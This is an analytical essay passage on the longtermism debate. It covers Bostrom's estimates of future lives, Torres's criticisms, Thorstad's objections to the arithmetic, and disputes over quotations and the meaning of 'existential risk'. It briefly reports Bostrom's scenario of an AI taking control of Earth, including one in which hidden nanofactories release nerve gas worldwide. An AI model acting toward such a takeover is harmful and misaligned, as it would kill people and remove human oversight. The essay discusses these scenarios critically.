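A year later, Bostrom made a new estimate in *Superintelligence*, in a box on the size of the cosmic endowment. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* describes it as an update of the 2003 figure. Bostrom first considers how far a civilization could spread using self-replicating probes that leave Earth, settle other star systems and build more probes there. The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so most galaxies are already receding too fast for the probes to catch. At half the speed of light, the probes could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars, and at 99% of the speed of light, about 2 × 10^20.

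If one star in ten had a planet that could house a billion people for a billion years, about 10^35 biological humans could live on those planets. Bostrom thinks this estimate is far too low, because people could also live in large rotating space habitats, which would raise the total to perhaps 10^43.

For digital people he needs to know how much computing the stars could power. A star like the Sun gives off about 10^26 watts. If solar collectors surrounded it and captured most of that energy, Bostrom estimates that computers could use it to perform 10^47 operations per second. The rest is multiplication and division:

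- 2 × 10^20 stars × 10^47 operations per second ≈ 10^67 operations per second
- 10^67 × 10^18 seconds, the time for which a typical star shines ≈ 10^85 operations
- 10^18 operations per second to run a human mind × about 3 × 10^9 seconds in a century ≈ 10^27 operations per life
- 10^85 ÷ 10^27 = 10^58 lives

This is a million times the 2013 estimate. Almost all of the increase comes from one assumption, that computers around each star would be 100,000 times more powerful. Bostrom also counts more stars and assumes they shine for longer, but he has each mind need ten times as much computation. He presents 10^58 as a lower bound, provided no alien civilizations compete for the stars.

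Bostrom illustrates this number by representing all the happiness in one life as a single teardrop of joy. The tears from 10^58 lives could fill Earth's oceans once every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. He ends by stressing the importance of making sure that they really are tears of joy. He therefore cares about the quality of these lives as well as their number, since a civilization that filled the stars with miserable minds would be a catastrophe on the same scale.

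The box appears in a chapter about what a superintelligence could do. Bostrom describes how an AI might take control of Earth and then considers how much of the universe it could use. He doesn't weigh the 10^58 lives against the lives of people now alive. Torres makes that comparison in Truthdig and infers that longtermists pioneered AI safety to make sure the digital people come to exist.

This inference has better support in *Superintelligence* than in "Astronomical Waste". Bostrom writes about the cosmic endowment in a book about AI, says that these lives hang in the balance, and states in his own voice that we should count digital minds. A defender can't reply that he was only telling utilitarians what their theory implies. But his explanation of why a superintelligence might be dangerous comes in later chapters about its goals, and doesn't depend on whether anyone could ever live in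 space.

### Torres's two buttons

In the short book *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, Torres turned Bostrom's 2013 comparison into a choice between two buttons, like the one they later put to Greaves and MacAskill. Here, the first button saves a billion people from electrocution, and the second reduces the probability of an existential catastrophe by an almost negligible amount. Torres writes that Bostrom would find the answer obvious and that, on his view, only a moral monster would save the billion. When announcing the book, Torres said one of its main contentions was that people might one day use longtermist ideas to justify atrocities.

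Torres's comparison has a basis in Bostrom, although Bostrom does not describe such a choice. Just after his calculation, Bostrom writes that "one might consequently argue" that the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a greater expected value than any "ordinary" good, such as saving a billion lives.

Bostrom derives this from premises he has already set out. He declines to settle which theory of value is correct and asks the reader to suppose that people's lives usually have positive value, and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also asks the reader to suppose that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. Together, these assumptions make up a simple version of the total view, and Bostrom says that one could relax them.

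The calculation also assumes that a one in a billion chance of saving a billion lives is as good as saving one life for certain. Philosophers call someone who accepts this assumption "risk-neutral". *Beyond Existential Risk*, a more recent paper by longtermists, describes the priority line from "Astronomical Waste" as advice for "risk-neutral totalist utilitarians". A risk-averse total utilitarian could reject Bostrom's comparison while agreeing with him about the value of every life.

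Bostrom goes on to recommend a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule applies when we act out of "impersonal concern for humankind as a whole". Bostrom calls it at best a rule of thumb and not absolutely valid, because there are clearly other moral ends. But he writes that altruism is scarce and that "we would do well" to concentrate it on existential safety if that achieves vastly more good. Later he argues that many other moral outlooks support reducing existential risk, including ones based on loyalty to humanity's shared projects or a duty to pass on what we inherited, though they may differ substantially over how much priority to give it.

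Bostrom is therefore recommending where to direct altruistic effort. He derives the comparison with a billion lives from his premises but never advises anyone to let a billion people die. Torres could answer that a strict consequentialist sees no deep difference between directing a donation elsewhere and declining to press a button. That is true, but maxipok as Bostrom states it leaves room for other obligations.

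The two-button case also omits Bostrom's next point, that saving a billion lives would almost certainly affect existential risk, for better or worse, and that this effect would matter more than the direct benefit. Suppose that a billion sudden deaths would make the collapse of civilization more likely, and so raise existential risk by one in a trillion. Preventing them would then reduce the risk 100 million times as much as the 10^-20 reduction in Bostrom's example, so by his own arithmetic he would have to save the billion people. Torres can stipulate that there are no such side effects, as philosophers often do, but a real decision-maker would have to take them into account.

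This reply won't satisfy everyone, since it justifies saving the billion people mainly because their deaths would be bad for the future. Bostrom also leaves open the possibility that saving them would increase existential risk, in which case his premises would count against doing so.

### Pascal's mugging and the size of the risk

In an endnote to this passage that Torres did not quote, Bostrom warns of "important unresolved issues" in adding up value across people, particularly with infinite values and "extremely small chances". He says he will not discuss these issues in the article.

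The best-known problem with extremely small chances is Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky named it in 2007, and Bostrom published a short dialogue about it in 2009. In a typical version, an unarmed man asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him tomorrow by magic. Pascal thinks the chance that the man will keep his promise is one in a quadrillion, or 10^-15. The man then promises 10^18 extra days of happy life. In expectation, Pascal gains 10^18 × 10^-15 = 1,000 happy days in exchange for his wallet, so it seems he should hand it over. If he decides the promise is even less likely to be kept, the mugger can offer a larger number of days.

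Most people think that Pascal should keep his wallet, but it is hard to say which step in the reasoning is wrong. Philosophers have suggested ignoring very small probabilities or limiting how valuable any outcome can be. These proposals have their own problems. For instance, someone who ignored every risk below one in a billion could ignore a billion separate risks that together made disaster likely.

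In both Bostrom's sentence and the mugger's offer, a vast number of lives makes up for a minute probability. Bostrom's sentence has a firmer basis, since astronomers can observe the stars, unlike the mugger's magic. But a change of 10^-20 is so small that we could not tell whether a donation, a law or a research paper had lowered existential risk by that amount or raised it. The sentence shows how much is at stake on Bostrom's assumptions, but nobody could use it to choose between two actual projects.

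Belfield made a similar concession in his 2021 response to Torres. He called the comparison a clear example of Bostrom stating an argument in a "very counterintuitive way", and noted that people had worried about this framing for more than a decade. He argued that longtermists don't need it, because the probabilities are much higher. Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thought the right policies could reduce it by 1 to 10%. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise begin the standard argument for longtermism by claiming that risks from technology are "worryingly high" and that society could do a lot to reduce them.

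In the 2013 article, Bostrom also reports that people who have studied the question typically estimate the total existential risk this century at 10–20%, though he warns that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment. In an informal poll of experts on global catastrophes, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19%. The British government's Stern Review of the economics of climate change assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which adds up to 9.5% over a century. But Bostrom writes that "perhaps the strongest reason" to regard the risk as significant is the size of what is at stake.

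The reply works well for decisions by a whole society. If governments could reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, they would save, in expectation, 80 million people now alive, and nobody would compare that with a mugging. The reply works less well for a single donor, whose money changes the risk very little even when the risk is high. For example, Greaves and MacAskill claim that $100 spent on safe superintelligence is worth a trillion lives. They assume 10^24 future people, so the $100 must reduce the risk by 10^12 ÷ 10^24 = 10^-12, or one in a trillion.

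A chance that small is not suspicious in itself. A billion dollars spent at the same rate would reduce the risk by one in 100,000, just as a million votes often decide an election although one vote rarely does. But the large population greatly changes how the spending compares with other charities. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, and assume that the catastrophe would kill them all, a reduction of one in a trillion for every $100 costs $12,500 per life saved. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that mosquito nets save a life for about $5,000. On these figures, AI safety does somewhat worse than mosquito nets for people now alive, and could be trillions of times better only if we also count future people.

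### Thorstad's objection to the arithmetic

Torres accepts Bostrom's arithmetic and treats the conclusion as a reason to reject his ethics. The philosopher David Thorstad, by contrast, works within a broadly total and consequentialist view but argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) that longtermists have inflated the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude.

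Thorstad begins with Bostrom's most cautious estimate, in which a billion people live on Earth for a billion years, for a total of 10^16 lives. Bostrom claims that reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would be worth at least 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8, or 100 million, lives. Thorstad points out that this is correct only if the reduction applies to cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe occurs at any point in the billion years. People today mostly influence the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few.

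The two kinds of risk behave very differently. A billion years contains 10 million centuries. If the risk in each century is r, humanity survives them all with probability

(1 − r)^10,000,000.

When r is 20%, the chance of survival is practically zero. For it to reach even 10^-8, r must fall to about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20%, so people would have to make every century roughly 100,000 times safer to achieve what Bostrom described as a tiny reduction. In a blog version of the argument, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad writes that Bostrom's estimate is "badly misleading", though not strictly false.

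We can see the effect by supposing that people reduce the risk by 10^-8 in this century only. If later centuries remain as dangerous as before, humanity can expect to last about 1/r centuries, with a billion lives in each. The expected gain is therefore

10^-8 × 10^9 ÷ r = 10 ÷ r lives.

The gain is 50 lives at a risk of 20% per century and 1,000 lives at 1%. Bostrom's figure for the same reduction was 100 million.

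This leads to what Thorstad calls a dialectical flip. Longtermists often cite high risk to show that their work is urgent. But if the risk stays high, humanity will probably die out soon anyway, so surviving one more century is worth much less.

A commenter on Thorstad's blog post replied that the risk may not stay high. Suppose humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction in each of the next ten centuries, after which the risk falls to one in a million per century. With a billion people alive at a time, the future would then hold about 3.5 × 10^14 lives in expectation. Reducing this century's risk by 10^-8 would be worth about 3.9 million lives. The commenter would give such a future at least a 5% chance, so the reduction would still be worth nearly 200,000 lives.

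The same reduction in risk, for the same number of people on the same planet, may be worth 50 lives or several million, depending on whether later centuries will be much safer than this one. Bostrom's multiplication leaves this factor out. Philosophers call the claim that later centuries will be much safer the "time of perils hypothesis." Thorstad agrees that the hypothesis, if true, would preserve a high value for reducing existential risk, but he has criticized it elsewhere.

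Thorstad also objects that longtermists estimate how many people the future could hold, when they need to know how many it probably will. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that, if current trends continue, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, about 300,000 times fewer than Bostrom's 10^16. The same problem affects estimates that include space settlement. Thorstad modifies a model in which humanity spreads at a tenth of the speed of light by assuming that settlers spend a thousand years developing each planet before moving on. With that change, the risk of extinction must be almost ten times lower before long-term projects do more good than global health programs.

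He leaves digital people out of his population estimates because we don't know whether anyone will create them or how their numbers would grow. His demographic argument therefore can't refute the figures of 10^52 and 10^58. But those figures are also estimates of capacity, since Bostrom calculated how many minds the stars could power without estimating how many anyone would choose to run.

### If humanity never leaves Earth

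Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 lives does not depend on posthumans, and he says explicitly that it ignores space colonization and software minds. Belfield argued that an even smaller number would be enough for longtermists, since there would still be trillions of future people if humanity lasted only as long as an average mammal species.

The table below shows, for each estimate, how large a reduction in risk would be worth a billion lives. It uses Bostrom's simple method, without Thorstad's corrections.

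| Lives counted | Assumptions | Reduction worth a billion lives |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^9 | Only people now alive | 1 in 8 |
| 10^14 | Ten billion people on Earth for a million years | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10^16 | A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 1 in 10 million |
| 10^32 | Biological humans in the reachable universe | 1 in 10^23 |
| 10^52 | Digital people, 2013 estimate | 1 in 10^43 |
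| 10^58 | Digital people, 2014 estimate | 1 in 10^49 |

Bostrom's total view leads to his conclusion even if humanity never leaves Earth, because a one in 10 million reduction in risk still outweighs a billion lives. The critics are therefore wrong if they mean that only a hope of settling space could lead someone to that conclusion. Space settlement and digital minds make the comparison look more absurd, which may be why Torres quotes the largest numbers.

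Olle Häggström's worry about political leaders doesn't depend on the estimates of 10^52 or 10^58 either. *Is existential risk a useless category* quotes him as saying that he found it hard to see a flaw in Bostrom's reasoning, although the conclusion troubled him. In his 2016 example, a US president hears that someone in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one in a million chance of destroying humanity. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, stopping this person is worth 10 billion lives, and a president who trusted the arithmetic might kill everyone in Germany with a nuclear attack. As with the two buttons, a careful calculation would have to include the risk that the attack would itself cause a catastrophe, but most people would not want the lives of 80 million Germans to depend on that calculation.

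Torres objects in *A Harmful Idea* that longtermists mislead the public by saying that future people matter, and the objection applies to every row of the table after the first. Most readers will agree that future people matter, because they take it to mean that people who will exist matter as much as we do. On the stronger versions of longtermism, Torres argues, improving the world also means creating as many people as possible. This is the dispute between the total and person-affecting views again, and it matters as much for 10^16 people on Earth as for 10^58 in computers.

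Defending the smaller estimate against Thorstad, however, brings the cosmic future back into the argument. Humanity can expect to last a billion years on Earth only if the risk of extinction becomes extremely low, and longtermists have to explain why it would. The commenter on Thorstad's post suggested space colonization and advanced AI. Bostrom gives three reasons to expect greater safety once humanity has mastered most physically possible technology. Self-sustaining colonies would survive a disaster on any one planet, fewer dangerous inventions would be left to discover, and superintelligent advisers would see threats coming.

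## Passages that seem to make light of present deaths

Critics also quote three passages to argue that longtermists make light of people's deaths. In two, Bostrom seems to treat wars, epidemics and the collapse of civilization as unimportant. In the third, Nick Beckstead, then a doctoral student at Rutgers University, seems to rank people in rich countries above people in poor ones.

A critic can copy an author's words exactly and still treat the author unfairly, but some kinds of unfairness damage the critic's case more than others. A quotation that makes the author appear to hold a view they reject is worthless as evidence. If the critic hides a condition, as Torres did by dropping "for standard utilitarians" from the priority line, a narrower claim remains once a reader puts the condition back. If the critic quotes accurately but describes the claim unkindly, in terms the author would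 not accept, the author still made the claim and has to defend it.

### "Mere ripples"

In Aeon, Torres wrote that for Bostrom the worst disasters and atrocities in history become "almost imperceptible trivialities", then quoted him as calling events such as the world wars, AIDS and Chernobyl "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres kept Bostrom's concession that these events were tragic for the people immediately affected. They cut the phrase "from the perspective of humankind as a whole", but their introduction mentions "this grand perspective", so readers still got the idea. In their short book, Torres had quoted the whole sentence and the one after it, then pointed out that the ripples would include the Holocaust.

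The line comes from a passage in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) on why people are badly prepared for extinction. Bostrom argues that people learned to cope with wild animals, poisonous food, car accidents, earthquakes, wars and epidemics by trial and error, because these happened many times over a long period. Nobody can learn that way from a disaster that leaves no survivors. After the remark about ripples, he adds that the recurring disasters have not "significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness" or decided the long-term fate of the species.

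Shortly before this passage, Bostrom tried to prevent the interpretation that Torres later gave it. He sorts risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. He classes a conventional world war, or a ten-year "Nazi-style Reich", as a disaster that humanity could endure. But he writes that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, calls both events "extremely horrible", and notes that persecuted ethnic groups might not survive them.

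In an online discussion of *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, the commenter AlexHT gave the usual reply that some things are bigger than others, but this doesn't make the smaller ones unimportant. That is a fair defense of the comparison, but it doesn't address Bostrom's next sentence, which is a claim about history.

The claim is only partly convincing as history. About 70 million people died in the Second World War, less than a tenth of one percent of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. But Bostrom's list also includes smallpox, which killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century and had been killing people for many centuries before. It is also too early to say that the Second World War had no effect on humanity's long-term fate. Two paragraphs later, Bostrom names the first atomic bomb test as the first existential risk that humans created,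 and the United States built that bomb because of the war.

Bostrom also assumes that seeing a catastrophe "from the perspective of humankind as a whole" means asking how much it changed the total of happiness and suffering. Many people would reject that measure because they think each murder wrongs a particular person, and that the size of the world's population has no bearing on how serious the wrong is. Torres can make this objection without misquoting Bostrom.

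Torres's quotation is therefore accurate but unkindly framed, since "trivialities" is Torres's word and Bostrom had called such events horrible. Others quoted Bostrom less carefully. In 2021, members of the community site MetaFilter discussed the Aeon essay under the headline *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life*, which left out Bostrom's concession about tragedy and didn't indicate what the ripples were. One member said they should probably read the article, after posting several paragraphs of opinion.

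### "A small misstep for mankind"

Torres uses the second Bostrom passage in a similar way. In Aeon, Torres says Bostrom argues that the breakdown of global civilization might be "a giant massacre for man" but, if humanity recovered and fulfilled its potential, would count as little more than "a small misstep for mankind". The words "little more than" are Torres's.

The original passage is in *The Future of Humanity*, a survey of possible futures by Bostrom (2009). He distinguishes disasters that end the species from those that kill a great many people. He thinks an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States would probably not cause extinction, nor would a pandemic that killed 95% of humanity, provided that some groups managed to quarantine themselves. The difference is that humanity cannot recover from extinction, and Bostrom makes this point by reworking Neil Armstrong's words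 on stepping onto the Moon.

In the next sentence he calls extinction "qualitatively distinct" from the collapse of civilization, but adds that morally and practically "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". In a note to this sentence, he asks how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than an event that "merely killed 99% of all humans". He says only that the answer "requires a theory of value", and refers readers to Parfit and two of his own papers, including "Astronomical Waste".

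Balwit objected that Torres had left out the line about unimaginably bad outcomes. Torres answered that the phrase plays almost no role in Bostrom's thought, while the concept of existential risk and the maxipok rule play a large one. Torres has a point about Bostrom's work as a whole. Bostrom built a research program on the difference between the two kinds of disaster, and a reader who follows his note to "Astronomical Waste" will find the huge gap in value that Torres describes. But that is a reason to quote "Astronomical Waste" instead of the passage Torres chose, where Bostrom leaves the size of the gap open and suggests an attitude quite unlike indifference.

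Balwit also argued that longtermists consider existential catastrophe more important without considering the collapse of civilization any less so. This is somewhat reassuring about how much they would grieve over a collapse, but it makes no difference to how someone should spend a fixed sum. If preventing extinction is worth a thousand times as much as preventing a collapse that humanity would survive, the money goes to preventing extinction.

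Torres hid a condition by leaving out the next sentence, but did not reverse the meaning. Bostrom does think a collapse differs in kind from extinction because humanity could recover from it. His suggestion about how we should regard the two is also tentative, since it begins with "perhaps". The full passage is poor evidence that Bostrom thinks billions of deaths would matter little.

Bostrom's paper also contains better evidence for Torres's point. In Current Affairs, Torres used the misstep line to explain why longtermists seem relaxed about climate change, which Bostrom discusses directly in his next section. He cites the Stern Review's estimate that unchecked warming would reduce welfare as much as a permanent 5 to 20% cut in consumption per person would. He calls this "a huge harm" in absolute terms and accepts that it might justify a range of policies. But he notes that world output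 per person rose by about 860% in the twentieth century, and he expects other influences on growth to leave the economic effects of warming "completely swamped".

A rise of 860% makes people 9.6 times as rich. If the same growth happened again and warming then took away 20%, they would still be 7.7 times as rich as at the start. These figures are averages, so they don't show what happens to people who drown in floods or whose island disappears, and the people who gain from growth may not be the people whom warming harms. Torres could have quoted this passage in full and still made their complaint about climate change.

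### Beckstead on rich and poor countries

The third passage, from Beckstead's (2013) doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, has caused the most anger. He writes that saving lives in poor countries may have much smaller "ripple effects" than saving lives in rich ones, because rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers. He concludes that it now seems more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal".

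In their short book, Torres quoted these lines, including the condition at the end, and described the view as a form of white supremacy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then co-director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, explained in the comments on *Response to Torres’ “The Case Against Longtermism”* that Torres was using the term as critical race theorists do, for a system in which white people benefit from the legacy of colonial privilege and keep it going. Most readers take the term to mean a belief that white people are superior, and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it unreasonable to expect them not to be hurt.

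Beckstead's main argument in the thesis is that, from a global perspective, what matters most is doing what is best for the path our descendants will follow. He reasons that humanity may survive for millions, billions or even trillions of years, so the expected value of the future is astronomically large. He also argues that some things we could do now would change the course of that future by more than a ridiculously small amount, and he counts an improvement of one part in a million as enough. He admits that his arguments are "highly speculative" and that he doesn't have great confidence in the conclusion.

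The lines about rich and poor countries are an example of what would change if Beckstead were right. If someone cures a child's blindness, the child's parents have more free time, the child grows up to be a more productive worker, and the effects spread to other people for generations. Beckstead thinks these later effects could matter more than the cure. Just before the disputed lines, he says he now thinks reducing the suffering of farm animals is much less important, compared with other things, than he used to, because he believes it does little to shape the far future. After the disputed lines, he turns to open questions, such as which existential risks are the largest.

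He also limits "important" to good and bad consequences for the world, setting aside questions of justice, special obligations and how much people today should sacrifice. He never suggests that a rich person's life is worth more in itself. He writes that, by ordinary humanitarian standards, saving lives is about equally important in rich and poor countries.

Balwit called Torres's use of the passage "particularly egregious" because Torres had taken three sentences from a 198-page thesis. She argued that other things are not equal, because a donation does more good in a poor country. Garrison, a commenter on Belfield's post, said the costs differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose saving a life costs $5,000 in a poor country and $5 million in a rich one. A donor who accepted Beckstead's reasoning should still give to the poor country unless the ripple effects of saving someone in the rich one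 were more than a thousand times as valuable.

Balwit also pointed to how Beckstead spent his own money. In 2010 he joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. It was then concerned only with global poverty. He founded its first group in the United States and gave away thousands of dollars while earning about $20,000 a year as a graduate student. Julia Wise, who corresponded with him in those years, recalled in the comments on Belfield's post that he gave 10% of his stipend to global poverty charities.

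Torres replied that they were criticizing an idea, and that Beckstead's donations, which they praised, did not improve the idea. They compared Balwit's defense to saying that a theory that requires us to kill babies is acceptable because, in practice, there is always some reason not to. Torres argued that a theory is badly wrong if, under it, people in poor countries get help only because helping them happens to be cheap.

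The condition that other things be equal does not fully answer this, because sometimes they nearly are. In a pandemic, a vaccine dose might cost the same to deliver in a poorer country as in a richer one, and save as many lives. Beckstead's reasoning would then favor the richer country, unless justice, which he sets aside, outweighed it. His donations are good evidence that he did not despise the poor, but they don't show that his reasoning is sound.

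Torres also claims that the passage follows directly from Beckstead's main argument, which would make it a problem for anyone who accepts his thesis. This goes too far, because Beckstead needs a further premise, that saving people in rich countries does more to improve the far future, and he supports it only by mentioning innovation and productivity. Earlier in the chapter, Beckstead distinguishes between speeding up the world's development and changing its direction. He says that saving a child might make the economy of the child's country grow very slightly faster, which is a change in speed. Bostrom calculates in "Astronomical Waste" that speed is worth very little compared with safety. Faster innovation could also bring dangerous inventions sooner. Ó hÉigeartaigh raised another doubt, that greater inequality may make societies less stable. A longtermist could therefore accept Beckstead's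 thesis but reject his example. Beckstead concedes that nobody knows how far ripple effects reach or whether they are good.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also applied the argument to the twelfth century. He suggested that it would have favored saving someone in what is now Turkey, then far ahead in science and technology, over someone in war-ravaged Britain. So the argument favors the most inventive places, regardless of race. But many of today's most inventive places became rich partly through colonialism, which is the pattern Torres's definition describes.

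Some longtermists were uncomfortable with the passage too. A commenter, jtm, who had put Torres's book on a course syllabus, found the quotation "very objectionable" and thought it needed much stronger evidence and a warning against arguments for favoring "people like ourselves". Dylan Balfour, who admired the thesis, looked up the passage and decided that the context did not significantly change its meaning. He thought the scholarly sense of "white supremacism" could apply to the claim, but stressed that this would not make Beckstead a white supremacist. Holly Elmore disagreed, saying that a philosophy student should be free to think hypothetically in a dissertation.

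The quotation is accurate. Balwit's complaint of selective quotation is weaker here than for "Astronomical Waste", because Torres's book gives the condition and Beckstead says in the first person that he finds the conclusion plausible. But the label is unfair, because most readers will understand it as an accusation of racism. Without it, Torres still has a reasonable objection to ranking lives by their economic side effects.

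### Judging a movement by what its members believe

Even a fair quotation shows only what one author thought. In his post, Belfield answered the charge about rich and poor countries by saying that longtermism "is not committed" to giving money to rich people alive today. He argued that if longtermists fund scientists in rich countries, they do so for the sake of future generations, who have no vote or voice. As jtm pointed out, Belfield had not quoted Beckstead, who was writing about which lives to save now.

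AlexHT defended longtermism in the same way against Torres's charge that it is a millennialist movement, one that expects a perfect world to replace this one soon. AlexHT wrote that some longtermists, perhaps including Bostrom, may expect that, but "these views are not longtermism". Another commenter on Torres's book called this a weak defense, arguing that if most people in a movement hold an unusual belief, critics may fairly blame the movement for it, even if its definition doesn't mention the belief. Otherwise, the commenter argued, any movement could protect itself by leaving whatever people found objectionable out of its definition. AlexHT largely accepted this, but asked critics to make clear when they were switching from criticizing the philosophy to criticizing the people.

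The commenter's principle is sensible. Voters, for example, judge a party by what its members do in office as well as by its manifesto. But a critic who applies the principle to a belief has to show that most members hold it. Beckstead's passage seems to fail this test, since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that he had found nothing in the longtermist or effective altruist literature that built on it. The idea behind Bostrom's "ripples" remark, that extinction would be far worse than any disaster humanity has survived, is much more common among longtermists, but they can hold it without measuring past disasters as he did.

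Ó hÉigeartaigh added that no field could withstand a critic who judged all of it by one paragraph of a thesis. To show how this would feel, he quoted a 2015 article by Torres about religious terrorism. Torres had imagined that 1% of the world's 2.76 billion Muslims in 2050, or 27.6 million people, might hold "active apocalyptic" views. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this fear-mongering but credited Torres with more nuanced writing on Islam since then. The comparison shows how little one paragraph can reveal about its author's other beliefs, let alone those of the author's colleagues, though it does not defend Beckstead.

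Torres responded by narrowing the target. In the discussion of the book, they said they were criticizing "Bostromism", the web of moral claims in Bostrom's work, which they described as a mixture of total utilitarianism and transhumanism. Quotations from Bostrom are the right evidence for a claim about Bostromism. To extend that claim to longtermists in general, Torres relies on Bostrom's influence, which they describe as a fact of intellectual history. Bostrom does have that kind of influence, but people often take up a thinker's question and reject the answer. Belfield called Bostrom "a groundbreaking visionary" and added that one can dispute many of his views.

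## What existential risk, potential and extinction mean in the founding texts

Bostrom's influence is clearest in the field's vocabulary, since others adopted his term "existential risk". If the term's meaning includes posthumans and space settlement, critics can cite the definition itself as evidence and don't need to quote a colorful sentence about ripples. Torres made this argument in two essays in June 2023 and developed it in academic articles in 2025.

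### From posthumanity to "longterm potential"

In 2002 Bostrom described existential risks as both global and "terminal". A terminal risk either annihilates its victims or cripples them so badly that they can never live anything like the life they aspire to. He counted a lifetime prison sentence as terminal for an individual. So from the beginning, the term covered disasters that humanity could survive.

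He divided these disasters into four kinds:

- bangs, in which intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly
- crunches, in which human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity
- shrieks, in which posthumanity arrives, but only in a very narrow form of what was possible and desirable
- whimpers, in which a posthuman civilization slowly and irreversibly loses almost everything we value

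Three of Bostrom's four definitions refer to posthumans. A crunch need not be unpleasant for anyone. One possible cause he gave was a world government, run by a "fundamentalist religious or ecological movement", that stops technological progress for good. Another was "technological arrest", where the step to a posthuman world proves too difficult. He himself noted that, on his definition, a humanity that failed to develop a technological civilization would already have fallen victim to an existential disaster. But he thought crunches were much less probable than bangs and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking.

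In the 2013 article, Bostrom reworded his definition of an existential risk to one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or permanently ruin most of its potential for "desirable future development". He also replaced posthumanity with a new benchmark, technological maturity, meaning "a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum" that is feasible. Humanity could fail by dying out before it reached maturity, by surviving but never reaching it (which he called permanent stagnation), by reaching it in a hopelessly flawed way, or by reaching it in good shape and ruining its prospects later.

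A mature civilization could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and create artificial minds. Bostrom explains in an endnote that these technologies need only be available, meaning that the civilization could develop and use them easily and quickly if it chose to.

Bostrom values technological maturity partly because it would allow people to get far more out of the same resources, including astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. He also argues that our present ideas about value may be confused, so we should want our descendants to have great powers and the wisdom to use them well. People with very different ideals could accept this second argument. But if a society chose to live simply forever and gave up the chance of maturity, Bostrom would still have to call that choice an existential catastrophe.

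In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*). He mentions neither posthumans nor technology in this definition, and he explains that he doesn't mean his focus on humanity to exclude the value of the environment, other animals or our successors. Readers can therefore take "potential" to mean whatever future they hope for.

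This flexibility makes the concept less precise. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* examines how much of our potential a catastrophe must destroy, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, wrote that it is "not completely clear what this notion amounts to". She asks whether to define an existential catastrophe as a loss of potential or of expected value. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of a wonderful future and some event cuts the chance to 1%. Most of the expected value is gone, but the wonderful future is still possible, so it is hard to say whether humanity has lost its potential. Torres (2015) discussed several difficulties of this kind in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, six years before the Current Affairs essay.

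### Torres's two essays of June 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Twelve days later, in the Salon essay *AI and the threat of “human extinction”* (Torres, 2023), Torres warned that some notable signatories did not mean what the public would think they meant. Most people understand human extinction as the permanent disappearance of Homo sapiens. Torres argued that people in the TESCREAL bundle care instead about whether we leave behind the right kind of successors, but added that not all the signatories belonged to the bundle.

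At the end of the month, in the Truthdig article *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres distinguished two meanings of "existential risk": the colloquial one, the risk that everyone will die, and the canonical one, the risk of anything that would prevent us from fulfilling our long-term potential. Torres takes fulfilling that potential to mean creating posthumans, colonizing the universe and filling computer simulations with trillions of happy digital people.

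Torres thinks we should obviously care about the first, because "you, your family and friends and everyone else would die a terrible death". They give several reasons for not caring about the second. If 10^58 digital people never exist, nobody loses anything. Trying to create them already harms people, such as the Kenyan workers whom an OpenAI contractor paid as little as $1.32 an hour to sort through descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. And the people who designed this future gave almost no thought to what Muslims, disabled people or anyone outside the West might want from it.

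Torres also wrote that Bostrom had "literally defined" the term to mean anything that would stop us from becoming technologically mature. That is about half right for the 2013 article, which counts a permanent failure to reach maturity as an existential catastrophe but says a civilization can reach maturity and still suffer one. Bostrom gives the example of a rich and capable civilization of machines that have no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth.

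In Truthdig, Torres also rejected work on AI risk in the colloquial sense, but for a different reason. Torres had once found the arguments somewhat convincing, but now thought that nobody had given a plausible account of how an AI could kill everyone. Bostrom had imagined hidden nanofactories releasing nerve gas all over the world at once. Torres argued that if defenders appealed to a superintelligence's ability to do things we cannot imagine, then anything might happen and there was nothing meaningful left to discuss. Defenders who answered instead that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention were, in Torres's view, open to Pascal's mugging.

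This half of the essay is about probability and doesn't depend on anyone's view of posthumans. A safety researcher who puts the risk at one in ten, and who worries only about people now alive, disagrees with Torres about what AI might do but agrees about why it would be terrible. The Pascal's mugging objection doesn't apply to this researcher, since one in ten is not a tiny chance.

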